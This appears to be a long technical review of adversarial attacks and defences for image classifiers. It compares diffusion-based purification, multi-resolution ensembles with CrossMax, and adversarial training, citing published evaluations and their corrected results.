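An attacker who knows about the purifier wants the gradient of the loss through all 100 denoising steps. Standard software stores every intermediate result, which takes more memory than a graphics card usually has. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

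In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked the full purifier using gradients computed through a shorter one, which removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. Under PGD with EOT, this lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84%, compared with 74.38% using the adjoint method. It lowered GDMP's accuracy to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, left DiffPure at 63.60%, overstating its robustness by almost 17 points.

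Li and colleagues computed the exact gradient with checkpointing, which stores only the image at each diffusion step and recalculates everything else when needed. This takes longer but uses far less memory. With 200 PGD steps and 20 random draws per step, they measured 45.83% accuracy for DiffPure. Doubling the draws gave 45.64% and doubling the PGD steps gave 46.16%, so a longer attack of the same kind would probably not do much better. This is more encouraging for the defence than the results for DRIFT and for DIGN without its filter, where accuracy kept falling as the number of draws rose.

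Attackers can also improve on PGD with EOT without running a longer attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argued that averaging gradients over every possible purification can mislead the attacker, because different purifications require different changes. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool and works within 10 to 30 steps.

### Steering the purifier

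*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) argues that the denoising network in a diffusion purifier has adversarial weaknesses of its own, like any other neural network, and that an attacker with an exact gradient can exploit them. Supporters of purification usually treat the purifier instead as a fixed filter that returns natural images whatever the input, so that the attacker has to find a perturbation that survives it.

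The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier's loss back through each denoising step. At each step, the gradient shows how to change the incoming image so that the network's noise estimate shifts in the attacker's favour. A slightly different estimate produces a slightly different image for the next step, and the differences can build up. The perturbation can therefore succeed even if purification removes it, as long as it leads the process to an image the classifier gets wrong.

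Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack with exact gradients optimises this whole path. They describe the attacker as changing the purifier's parameters, which is a little misleading, since only the network's inputs change, not its weights. The theorem explains what the attack acts on, but only experiments can show how much damage a perturbation of 8/255 can do.

They found that several earlier experiments had used faulty gradients. In some code, a rounding error made the backward pass run the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. Other code left out the gradient that flows through GDMP's pull towards the input. Many attacks also averaged too few random draws. With these problems fixed, DiffPure's accuracy in a test with one purification per image fell from the previously reported 62.11% to 48.05%.

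Correct gradients also removed most of the benefit of specialised attacks. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, DiffHammer fooled only three more images out of 256 than the ordinary attack did. Against GDMP, it did worse than the ordinary attack, leaving 25.39% accuracy instead of 16.8%. Kassis and colleagues take this as support for their theory, because an attack that can already steer the purifier doesn't need to treat its vulnerable paths specially.

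### Retries and votes

DiffPure draws new noise each time it purifies an image, so a perturbed image that fails to fool the model once may succeed on the next try. An attacker who can resubmit the image can exploit this, a problem researchers call resubmission risk. A test that purifies each image only once does not measure this risk.

Suppose each purified copy of an image independently fools the classifier with probability 0.2. The chance that at least one of ten copies fools it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the system takes a majority vote over the ten copies, the attacker needs six or more to fool the classifier, which happens about 0.6% of the time. Voting doesn't help when each copy is likely to fool the classifier, though. If that probability is 0.7, six or more copies fool it 85% of the time. Voting over ten copies also takes ten times as much computation.

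Kassis and colleagues tested DiffPure and GDMP on 256 CIFAR-10 test images with perturbations of up to 8/255. When a single failure among ten purified copies counted as a success for the attacker, DiffPure's accuracy was 17.19% and GDMP's was 7.03%. Under majority vote, DiffPure's accuracy was 39.45% and GDMP's was 16.8%.

Which figure matters more depends on the system. A login system can block someone after a few failed attempts, but a spammer can usually keep sending variations of a message until one gets through the filter.

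Counting any failure can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Kassis and colleagues checked ten copies at every step of the attack, for up to 100 steps, and stopped at the first success. The defense therefore had up to 1,000 chances to fail on each image, and a perturbation that worked once might rarely work again. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) instead saved the final perturbed images from the attack, then tested 50 newly purified copies of each. Under this test, DiffPure's accuracy against an earlier attack, DiffAttack, was 61.57%, compared with 46.88% in the paper that introduced the attack.

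Their own attack, which also used exact gradients, still reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 41.76% on CIFAR-10. BPDA reduced it only to 86.08%, so an evaluation that relied on BPDA would have missed more than half of the successful attacks. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure with a ResNet-50 classifier scored 22%, compared with the original 40.93%, though Du and colleagues tested only 100 images.

These are the main results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

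| Evaluation | Attacker's gradient | How the test counts purified copies | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One copy | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shorter purifier | One copy | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | Exact | One copy | 45.83% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Combined answer from 50 copies | 41.76% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Majority of ten copies | 39.45% |
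| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All ten copies must be right | 17.19% |

Four tests by separate groups put DiffPure's accuracy between 39% and 47% when the attacker gets one try or the system combines several copies. The tests used different classifiers and images, so gaps of a few points mean little. All four results are far below the original claim but far above zero, where the strongest transformations of Guo and colleagues ended up.

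The original l2 result held up much better. Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58% at a budget of 0.5, and Du and colleagues measured 77.65% with 50 copies and 70.00% with one.

### Smooth changes and rebuilding from pure noise

Voting helped DiffPure because the noise DiffPure adds masks many ordinary perturbations, which change each pixel sharply relative to its neighbours. Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack from smooth, low-frequency changes that spread over many pixels. The attack passes the image through a series of filters that average each pixel with its neighbours, learning separate averaging weights for every pixel. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 copies, and to 0% on ImageNet.

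This attack limits a perceptual distance, LPIPS, instead of staying within the 8/255 budget. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. Kassis and colleagues set the limit at 0.05, which earlier work had found hard to notice. Because the budgets differ, the result doesn't show that DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 is 3%. But supporters had presented purification as a defence against attacks nobody had planned for, and this was such an attack. Combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier didn't help either; accuracy was then 0.78%.

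MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, tries to keep the perturbation out entirely by generating a new image from pure noise and using the input only as a guide to what the image should show. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, the guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't compute by default. Kassis and colleagues found that, for this reason, the original test never gave the attacker a meaningful gradient. When they used the correct one, accuracy fell to 2.73%.

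That last figure counts an image as broken if any of 128 copies fails, which is an extremely strict test. If each copy independently failed 3% of the time, at least one of the 128 would fail 98% of the time. Accuracy under majority vote is a better guide to how well the defence works, and it was 25.78%, still lower than DiffPure's 39.45%.

### How much of the protection is randomness?

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested whether DiffPure works by removing perturbations or by being unpredictable. They gave the attacker the exact random numbers that DiffPure would use. If DiffPure worked mainly by removing perturbations, this should have helped the attacker little.

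Liu and colleagues found that DiffPure was much less robust when attackers knew its random numbers. They tested one version that adds fresh noise at every denoising step and another that adds noise only at the start. Against attackers who didn't know the random numbers, the two scored 47.27% and 42.19%. Against attackers who did, they scored 16.8% and 4.98%, according to figures cited in *PurSAMERE* (Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues, 2026). When attackers knew only the starting noise, the version with fresh noise at every step kept much of its robustness, while the other lost almost all of it.

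Supporters can fairly say that this protection is real. The defense can legitimately rely on fresh random numbers that the attacker doesn't know. The attacker then needs one perturbation that works across future draws, which is harder to find than one for a known draw. Li and colleagues also found that more draws and more steps didn't help, which suggests that the remaining 40% or so isn't just the result of a noisy attack.

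But how well randomness protects depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Crediting randomness for the protection also leaves little support for the original argument that the diffusion model pulls an altered image back to a natural one. Liu and colleagues concluded that these purifiers can be weak at removing perturbations, and proposed training the diffusion model on perturbed images to improve them. When the attacker knew the random numbers, this training raised the accuracy of the version with noise only at the start from 4.98% to 39.16%. The accuracy of the fully random version hardly changed, from 16.8% to 17.09%.

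### Purifiers trained or redesigned for the task

DiffPure adds noise to perturbed images, then removes it with a diffusion model that was trained to denoise clean images. ADBM, the defence of Li and colleagues, fine-tunes such a model on noisy perturbed images, teaching it to remove the perturbations gradually along with the noise. The perturbations come from an attack on the classifier, which stays unchanged. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training, and the finished purifier needs one to five denoising steps instead of 100.

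Under PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 draws, ADBM scored 47.7% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while DiffPure scored 42.2%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about two points, so the gain is probably real but modest.

Li and colleagues' results offer better support for the claim that purifiers handle unfamiliar attacks. They also tried l2 perturbations with a budget of 1 and l1 perturbations, which limit the sum of all the changes, with a budget of 12. ADBM had trained only on l-infinity perturbations, as had the adversarially trained networks they compared it with:

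| Defence | l-infinity, 8/255 | l1, 12 | l2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best adversarially trained network | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |
| DiffPure | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

The purifiers do much worse against the expected attack and much better against the other two. The comparison isn't perfect, because Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on the adversarially trained networks and PGD with EOT on the purifiers, but they chose the attack that works better on each.

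ADBM also did well against attackers who couldn't see inside the system. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, its accuracy was about 93% under three query-based attacks and a transfer attack, almost the same as on unaltered images. DiffPure did nearly as well, while the best adversarially trained network scored between 67% and 89%. The transfer attack used perturbations made against a classifier with no purifier, so it didn't test an attacker who trains their own. Kassis and colleagues didn't include ADBM in their main tests, but they expect their results to apply to most variants of DiffPure. ADBM's fine-tuning gives no obvious protection against smooth changes or repeated attempts.

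*PurSAMERE* describes a deterministic purifier. It searches near the input for an image that a denoising network can reconstruct accurately after noise is added, and prefers one where small shifts don't increase the error much. Hoang and colleagues argue that such images lie near peaks in the distribution of natural images, where classifiers should be more reliable. The method fixes its random numbers in advance and assumes that the attacker knows them. An attacker therefore gains nothing by resubmitting the same image, but can check in advance exactly which images will fool the classifier.

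On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Hoang and colleagues report 69.08% robust accuracy under 20 steps of BPDA and 67.9% under 200 steps, with the 200-step result measured on 1,000 test images. They also report 63.9% for l2 and 66.9% for l1 perturbations, at the same budgets as Li and colleagues. Clean accuracy is about 85%. Hoang and colleagues trained the classifier partly on purified images, so this version loses the advantage of working with any existing classifier.

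These figures are well above those for DiffPure and ADBM, but the attacks were weaker because BPDA treated the purifier as if it had returned the image unchanged, which gave the attacker no information about how to steer the search. Better gradients cut DiffPure's accuracy to about half of its score under BPDA, and GDMP's to about a third. Hoang and colleagues' purifier follows gradients during its own search, so an exact attack would need gradients of gradients, as with MimicDiffusion. Checkpointing could probably make that feasible. Until someone tries it, 69% is better read as a score against BPDA than as an estimate of the purifier's robustness.

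## The case for showing the model several resolutions at once

A diffusion purifier is meant to return an altered image to its natural state. Some researchers propose leaving the perturbation in place and changing what the model relies on, guided by human vision. People usually see an object as a stream of slightly different images, because the object moves, the light changes and their eyes keep shifting, while a classifier usually gets a single grid of pixels.

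Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, compare showing a model several resolutions at once to the way the eye sees. The eye constantly makes small involuntary jumps of about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). The centre of the eye can resolve about one arcminute, so even the smallest jump shifts the image by at least one "pixel". Larger movements carry an object from the sharp centre of vision to the edge, where it looks blurrier and less colourful. The usual explanation for the small jumps is that they stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision robust, because all this movement disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel values but preserves the shape of an object such as a dog. A model that sees similar variety should then learn to use the features people use.

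They also point to earlier experiments in which adversarial images partly fooled people who saw them only very briefly. They speculate that a short glimpse gives the brain too few views of the image, as is always the case for an ordinary classifier.

In the essay *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort argues that adversarial training can't replace this kind of redesign because it fixes mistakes one at a time and there are far too many of them. Fort also considers the objection that human vision might fail against a white-box attacker, which it has never faced because nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Fort thinks that small perturbations that fool people mostly don't exist. That may be right, but it is a conjecture, and much of the appeal of copying human vision depends on it.

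### Earlier designs based on the eye and brain

The best-known earlier attempt is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process visual input. Dapello and colleagues compared the internal activity of 30 image-recognition networks with recordings from 102 neurons in macaque V1. Networks whose activity better predicted the neurons' responses also tended to withstand weak attacks better (correlation 0.85).

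They therefore replaced the first part of a standard network with a fixed simulation of V1. Each of its 512 filters responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. Real neurons respond a little differently each time the same image is shown, so the simulation adds random noise that increases with the strength of the response.

On ImageNet, VOneNet averaged 51.1% accuracy across six attacks, compared with 16.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 52.3% for an adversarially trained one. Its clean accuracy was 71.7%, compared with 62.4% for the adversarially trained network. However, the attacks used tiny budgets. The larger l-infinity budget was 1/255, a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet, and the smaller was 1/1020, less than one step of colour. At 4/255, the budget used to train the adversarially trained network, VOneNet's accuracy fell almost to chance.

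Most of the gain also depended on the noise. A version built without it was 30.6 percentage points less accurate under attack. Some of that difference arises because randomness makes a model harder to attack, although Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each attack step. But when they trained with noise and switched it off for the attack and the test, more than half of the gain remained, so training with noise seems to have made the later layers more robust. The versions with and without noise predicted the macaque neurons about equally well, but the one with noise was far more robust, so resemblance to V1 explains less than the original correlation suggested.

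Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, imitated the eye rather than the cortex. Their method, R-Blur, adds noise to the image, picks a focus point, and blurs and greys the image more with distance from that point. At test time it uses five focus points, which another network chooses by predicting where a person would look.

R-Blur was more robust than VOneNet's simulated V1, but much less robust than adversarial training. On ImageNet, with l-infinity budgets of up to about 2/255, R-Blur scored 17.2% under attack, VOneNet 11.9% and adversarial training 43.5%. R-Blur was also slightly less accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images, at 60.5% to 61.3%, but it did better on images with ordinary damage such as fog or motion blur. Shah and Raj removed its parts one by one and found that the noise in training mattered most, followed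 by the blur. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) extends VOneNet by placing a simulated retina in front of the simulated V1.

### Four resolutions in one input

Fort and Lakshminarayanan made much larger claims for a design based more loosely on the eye. It takes a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels, makes smaller copies of 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4, and enlarges them to the original size. It then adds random noise to all four versions, randomly shifts each by up to three pixels, and makes small random changes to their contrast and colour. Finally, it stacks the four colour images into one input with 12 channels instead of three.

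The network classifies the whole stack at once, rather than classifying four copies separately and taking a vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from ResNet-152, a large network already trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained it briefly on the stacked images. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, had to be small, because with a larger one the network still classified clean images well but was not robust.

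The coarse copies limit what an attacker can do but don't prevent attacks. If the attacker raises every pixel in an 8-by-8 block by 8 steps, the average of the block also rises by 8 steps, so an l-infinity perturbation can reach the coarsest copy at full strength. But that copy has only 48 independent values, compared with 3,072 in the original, so the attacker has far fewer values in which to make small changes that add up. The full-resolution copy is still in the stack, and only training discourages the network from relying on it.

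### Asking the intermediate layers

The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. A deep network processes an image in stages, from edges and textures in the early layers to whole objects in the late ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple linear classifier on the activity of each layer to get a separate prediction from each one.

They then attacked the final prediction of an ordinary ResNet-152 at 8/255. When the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, most intermediate layers still indicated "dog", and only the last few changed their answer. Attacks on early or middle layers also mainly affected layers close to the one they targeted. A system that uses the output of every layer might therefore detect a successful attack on one part of the network.

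This experiment shows that a perturbation made for one layer transfers poorly to the others. An attacker who knows the defence would attack many layers at once, and the experiment gives little evidence of how hard that is. DRIFT's theorem about its filters has the same limitation.

### How CrossMax combines the layers

Averaging the layers' scores would let an attacker win by making one layer extremely confident in the wrong answer. CrossMax is a rule for preventing this. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so that a single extravagant bid has limited influence. The rule has three steps:

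1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's resulting scores, subtract the highest that any layer gives that class.
3. For each class, take the median across layers. The class with the highest median wins.

Suppose that an attacker has altered a picture of a dog and made the late layer very confident that it shows a car. Each cell gives the original score, then the score after step 1, then the score after step 2:

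| | Dog | Car | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 4 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −2 → −2 | 1 → −3 → −1 |
| Middle layer | 5 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −3 → −3 | 3 → −2 → 0 |
| Late layer | 2 → −10 → −10 | 12 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −11 → −9 |
| Average of original scores | 3.7 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The average gives "car" because the late layer's 12 outweighs the other scores, while CrossMax gives "dog". To change CrossMax's answer, the attacker would have to make "car" beat "dog" in a second layer.

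Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the median score for models of equal quality. For the layers of a single network, they used the third-highest score because early layers are less accurate. The choice seems to matter little. A public reimplementation, *self ensembling resnet152*, uses the second-highest score, and the reported difference is about 1–2%.

In a test on ten separately trained networks at 4/255, the median alone gave 4% accuracy. Adding both subtractions in the order above raised accuracy to 22%, but reversing their order lowered it to zero.

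### The claimed results

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the design against perturbations of up to 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for random defences. On CIFAR-10, the stacked input alone gave 41% robust accuracy. Adding the intermediate layers raised this to 53%, and combining three such systems with CrossMax raised it to 72%, with 90% clean accuracy. The best adversarially trained model scored 73.7%. On CIFAR-100, the three-system version scored 48.2%, above the previous best of 42.7%.

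These networks had never trained on a perturbed image. With a little adversarial training, their scores rose to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100, which would have been the best in the world on both. Fort estimated that the method used a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing that rival methods needed.

The CIFAR-10 lead is uncertain because the test used only 128 images, which gives a score of 78% a standard error of nearly four points. The CIFAR-100 test used 512 images, but its result depends on the counting method. The headline figures seem to come from classifying the attacked images once more, with fresh noise. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also report how many images withstood both attacks while the attacks were running. By that count, the CIFAR-100 system scored 37.3% without adversarial training, which is below the previous best, and 43.0% with adversarial training, which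 is about equal to the previous best.

Attacks on an ordinary network produce perturbations that look like television static, but attacks on this design, with a budget of up to 128/255, produced changes that people could recognise. An attack meant to turn a pear into an apple added an edge down the middle, making two apples. A cloud became a snowy mountain, and an elephant turned green and spiky when the target was a dinosaur. When started from a plain grey square, the same procedure produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations usually make sense to people will also be robust, and offered these pictures as support.

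### The attack by Zhang and colleagues

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, suspected that the defence had mainly made its gradients hard to use. They first checked whether the original evaluation was strong enough to measure robustness, using a unit test that alters a model so that an adversarial example certainly exists within the budget, then checks whether the attack finds it. A sound attack should almost always succeed, but the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time.

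They then attacked the defence itself at 8/255, using 100 images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack lowered accuracy from 88.9% on clean images to 61.8%, and a long run of PGD lowered it to 54.0%.

The largest clue came from CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average while making the perturbations, then tested those perturbations on the real defence. Accuracy fell to 32.6%. The attack was much more effective with the average than with CrossMax, even though the average misrepresents how the defence combines its layers.

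In the dog example, "dog" has the highest score in both the early and middle layers, so step 1 subtracts the dog score from itself and leaves zero. Small changes to either layer therefore can't move dog's final score. Car's final score depends only on the early layer, which supplies the median. The exact gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker how to make the middle layer score "car" above "dog", even though doing so would be enough for the attack to succeed. With a plain average, every layer contributes to the gradient, so the attacker can target all of them at once.

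The best combination of techniques reduced accuracy to 10.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 47.9%, and the best combination reduced it to 13.6%. With 100 images, the standard error of these low figures is about three points, far smaller than the drops of 34 and 51 points.

Zhang and colleagues compare the design with ME-Net, a 2019 defence that randomly deletes pixels and fills them in using the large-scale structure of the image. ME-Net also relied on randomness and on the idea that broad structure survives better than fine detail. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken it, along with twelve other defences.

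### The error in the first version

Zhang and colleagues' first version wrongly reported that the attack left almost no accuracy. Fort (2025) explains the mistake in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds and limited the perturbation in each round to 8/255, but it measured that limit from the previous round's image instead of the original. The total change was 8/255 after one round, about 15.8/255 after two and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255. At that size, the perturbation hid the picture in noise.

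Fort found the error in December 2024 after failing to reproduce the results. Jie Zhang agreed with the diagnosis by email. Two days later, senior author Florian Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake, and the group corrected its figures to those above. The correction matters because keeping 14% accuracy is different from keeping none, but the original claim still doesn't hold. Within the proper budget, the attack removed more than two-thirds of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured on CIFAR-100, and more than four-fifths on CIFAR-10.

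Fort objects that Zhang and colleagues attacked a weak version, built from a short public demonstration. When Fort ran an adaptive attack on a stronger model that used all 54 layers of ResNet-152, the model kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. The objection is reasonable, and a full system might well be harder to break. But Fort calls the figure preliminary and gives few details of the attack, so it's hard to know how much further a stronger attack could lower it. Even 20% would be less than half of the original 48%, and well below the 42.7% that the best adversarially trained model had reached under AutoAttack.

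As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published another adaptive test of the design. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) provides the nearest recent evidence, though for a different kind of ensemble. It tested vision-language models that each use several image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers the language model can use. The weakest encoder limited each model's robustness. CrossMax is meant to stop one bad member from deciding the answer, but when all the members are fragile, as ordinary networks and their layers are, a better way of combining them has little robustness to draw on.

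### Why readable perturbations don't prove robustness

An attack that draws a second apple shows that the model has learned something about apples, but the model may still use features people can't see. Gradient descent returns only one of a vast number of possible perturbations, and the one that turned the pear into two apples had a budget sixteen times the standard 8/255. A model is robust at 8/255 only if no perturbation within that budget works, whether or not people can recognize what it draws. Zhang and colleagues found one that worked for most of the images they tried.

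Fort and Lakshminarayanan's own experiments suggest that the readable pictures have another source, which is how the attack builds its perturbation. They changed only this while attacking undefended models, both ordinary classifiers and CLIP, which matches images with text. A standard attack on CLIP, aimed at a description of the University of Cambridge, produced static. Adding random noise during the attack brought out a hint of structure, and adding random shifts produced recognisable buildings. When they also built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, they got a clear picture.

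The model under attack was just as fragile throughout. Noise, shifts and multiple resolutions were enough to make the result readable. The defence builds all three into the network, so any gradient computed through the network also passes through them. For example, if shrinking averages blocks of pixels, the part of the gradient from the 4-by-4 copy is spread evenly over blocks of 64 pixels, so it will look smooth and broad whatever the network has learned.

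Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran the grey-square procedure on the leading adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model and got suggestive patterns that fell short of real images, while their own model produced clear ones. Yet the adversarially trained model kept 42.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the multi-resolution model that Zhang and colleagues attacked kept 13.6% under their best attack. The model with the clearer pictures appears to be less robust, though the size of the gap is uncertain because nobody ran the same adaptive attack on both.

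## The case for training the model to ignore perturbations

Adversarial training has been the benchmark for most of the defences so far, and few have clearly beaten it under a strong adaptive attack. It trains the model on perturbed images with their correct labels and leaves the input unchanged. Supporters argue that this addresses the source of the problem, because the model responds to patterns it should ignore. There is also no filter or purifier for an attacker to bypass.

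### What the training minimises

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget. The training problem becomes

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximization finds the attacker's best perturbation, the one that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the model's weights to reduce that loss, as in ordinary training. If the worst-case loss on an image is close to zero, no perturbation within the budget can fool the model on that image. The objective therefore covers every perturbation within the budget, not just those produced by one known attack.

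For their CIFAR-10 model, with a budget of 8/255, one training step went like this:

1. Take a batch of training images with their labels. One of them might be a dog.
2. Attack the model as it currently stands, using seven steps of PGD that each move every colour value by 2 steps out of 255. The model might now classify the dog as a cat.
3. Keep the label "dog". Compute the loss on the perturbed image, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
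4. Move the weights slightly so that the loss falls, then throw the perturbation away.

The next time the dog comes up, the weights have changed, so the attack starts again from scratch.

Step 3 ignores the fact that changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut for smooth functions by proving that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because neural networks aren't perfectly smooth and PGD finds only an approximately worst perturbation. Even so, Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily during training.

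The method needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the one-step fast gradient sign method at large budgets, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. Very small networks trained against PGD put every image in the same class, although they could learn the task from unaltered images. A robust model has to give the same answer throughout a small box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes.

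TRADES, a popular variant from 2019, uses separate loss terms for accuracy and for stability under perturbation. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the largest change in the model's predictions that a perturbation can cause. Raising β makes the predictions more stable but often lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat.

### Why it has held up under attack

Most input transformations failed once attackers found a usable gradient. An adversarially trained network has the same structure as an undefended one, with no extra component that hides its gradient, so standard attacks run on it as designed. The defender has also been running a white-box attack on the model throughout training, so they already have a good idea of how it handles similar attacks.

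Mądry and colleagues trained models to ignore perturbations, then published them and invited others to break them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack and also lists the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. It gives 44.04% accuracy under attack for a CIFAR-10 model from their paper, compared with the original 45.8%, so years of better attacks have lowered its measured accuracy by less than two percentage points. Four other defences on the list, from 2019 and 2020, also changed how the network learns, for example by penalising certain gradients, but they score below 2%. Changing the training therefore isn't enough by itself.

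Scionis and colleagues checked this more systematically by comparing AutoAttack with a large pool of other attacks on 20 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. For l-infinity perturbations across a range of budgets, AutoAttack alone did between 98.6% and 99.9% of the damage done by the whole pool. Someone may still invent a much better attack, but the usual benchmark seems close to the limit of current methods for these models. It was far from that limit for random transformations and the multi-resolution design.

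This training does not guarantee robustness. The objective would guarantee it if the defender could find the worst perturbation for every image, but PGD can miss that perturbation. Training also covers only the training images and the kind of perturbation that the inner attack produces. Even with ordinary image damage, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* that training a network on blurred images hardly helped it with noisy ones.

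### Why accurate models are fragile

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses an artificial task to explain why ordinary training doesn't teach a model to withstand perturbations, even if the model can learn to. In this task, the most accurate model has to be vulnerable to perturbations.

The task has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with a mean of 0.03 × y and a variance of 1. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only about 51% of the time.

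Averaging them keeps the mean at 0.03 × y but reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 1/√10,000, or 0.01. The average is therefore typically three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

An attacker may now change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong class changes its mean from 0.03 × y to −0.03 × y. The average of the weak features is then three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to about 0.1%, although each change is only 6% of the feature's normal random variation. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 is too small to change its sign. A model that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

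The arithmetic resembles that of the linear cat classifier, where many tiny changes added up. Tsipras and colleagues add that the model relies on such fragile features because they are the best evidence available. Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so it favors a model that is right 99.9% of the time over one that is right 95% of the time, however much data is used.

Combining the features differently doesn't avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this task, a model with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. A model with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

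The strong feature is wrong in 5% of clean examples, where it usually conflicts with the weak ones. A model that is wrong on only 1% of clean examples can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. The attacker creates the same conflict in the 95% of examples where the strong feature is right, by reversing the weak ones. The model can't distinguish these conflicts from the natural ones, so it again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, or in 19% of all examples.

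### Do real images have such features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary photographs contain many predictive patterns of this kind, which people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it looks, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled +1 and −1,

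- a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero;
- it is robustly useful if the average of the minimum of y · f(x + δ), over all allowed δ, is also above zero.

The weak features in the artificial task are useful but not robust, because the attacker turns their average from 0.03 into −0.03.

Ilyas and colleagues supported this with two training sets. To make one of them, they added a small perturbation to each image so that an ordinary network put it in a randomly chosen class, then changed the label to match. A picture of a dog, with changes too small to notice, might now be labelled "cat", so the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on this dataset, and it did well on normal images with correct labels. The new network could only have learned about cats from the perturbations, so these must have contained patterns that also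 appear in real pictures of cats.

The other training set was meant to contain only robust features. For each original image, the researchers started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until an adversarially trained network's last internal layer responded as it did to the original. A new network trained on these pictures without any attacks was accurate and fairly robust. When they built the dataset using an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The fragility therefore depends on the features in the training data as well as on how the network learns.

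This account also explains why perturbations transfer between models, because two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same useful but fragile patterns. It is also a reason to prefer training the model to cleaning its inputs. If a perturbation is made of patterns that occur in natural photographs, a purifier that has learned what natural photographs look like is unlikely to remove it, but training can teach the model to stop relying on those patterns.

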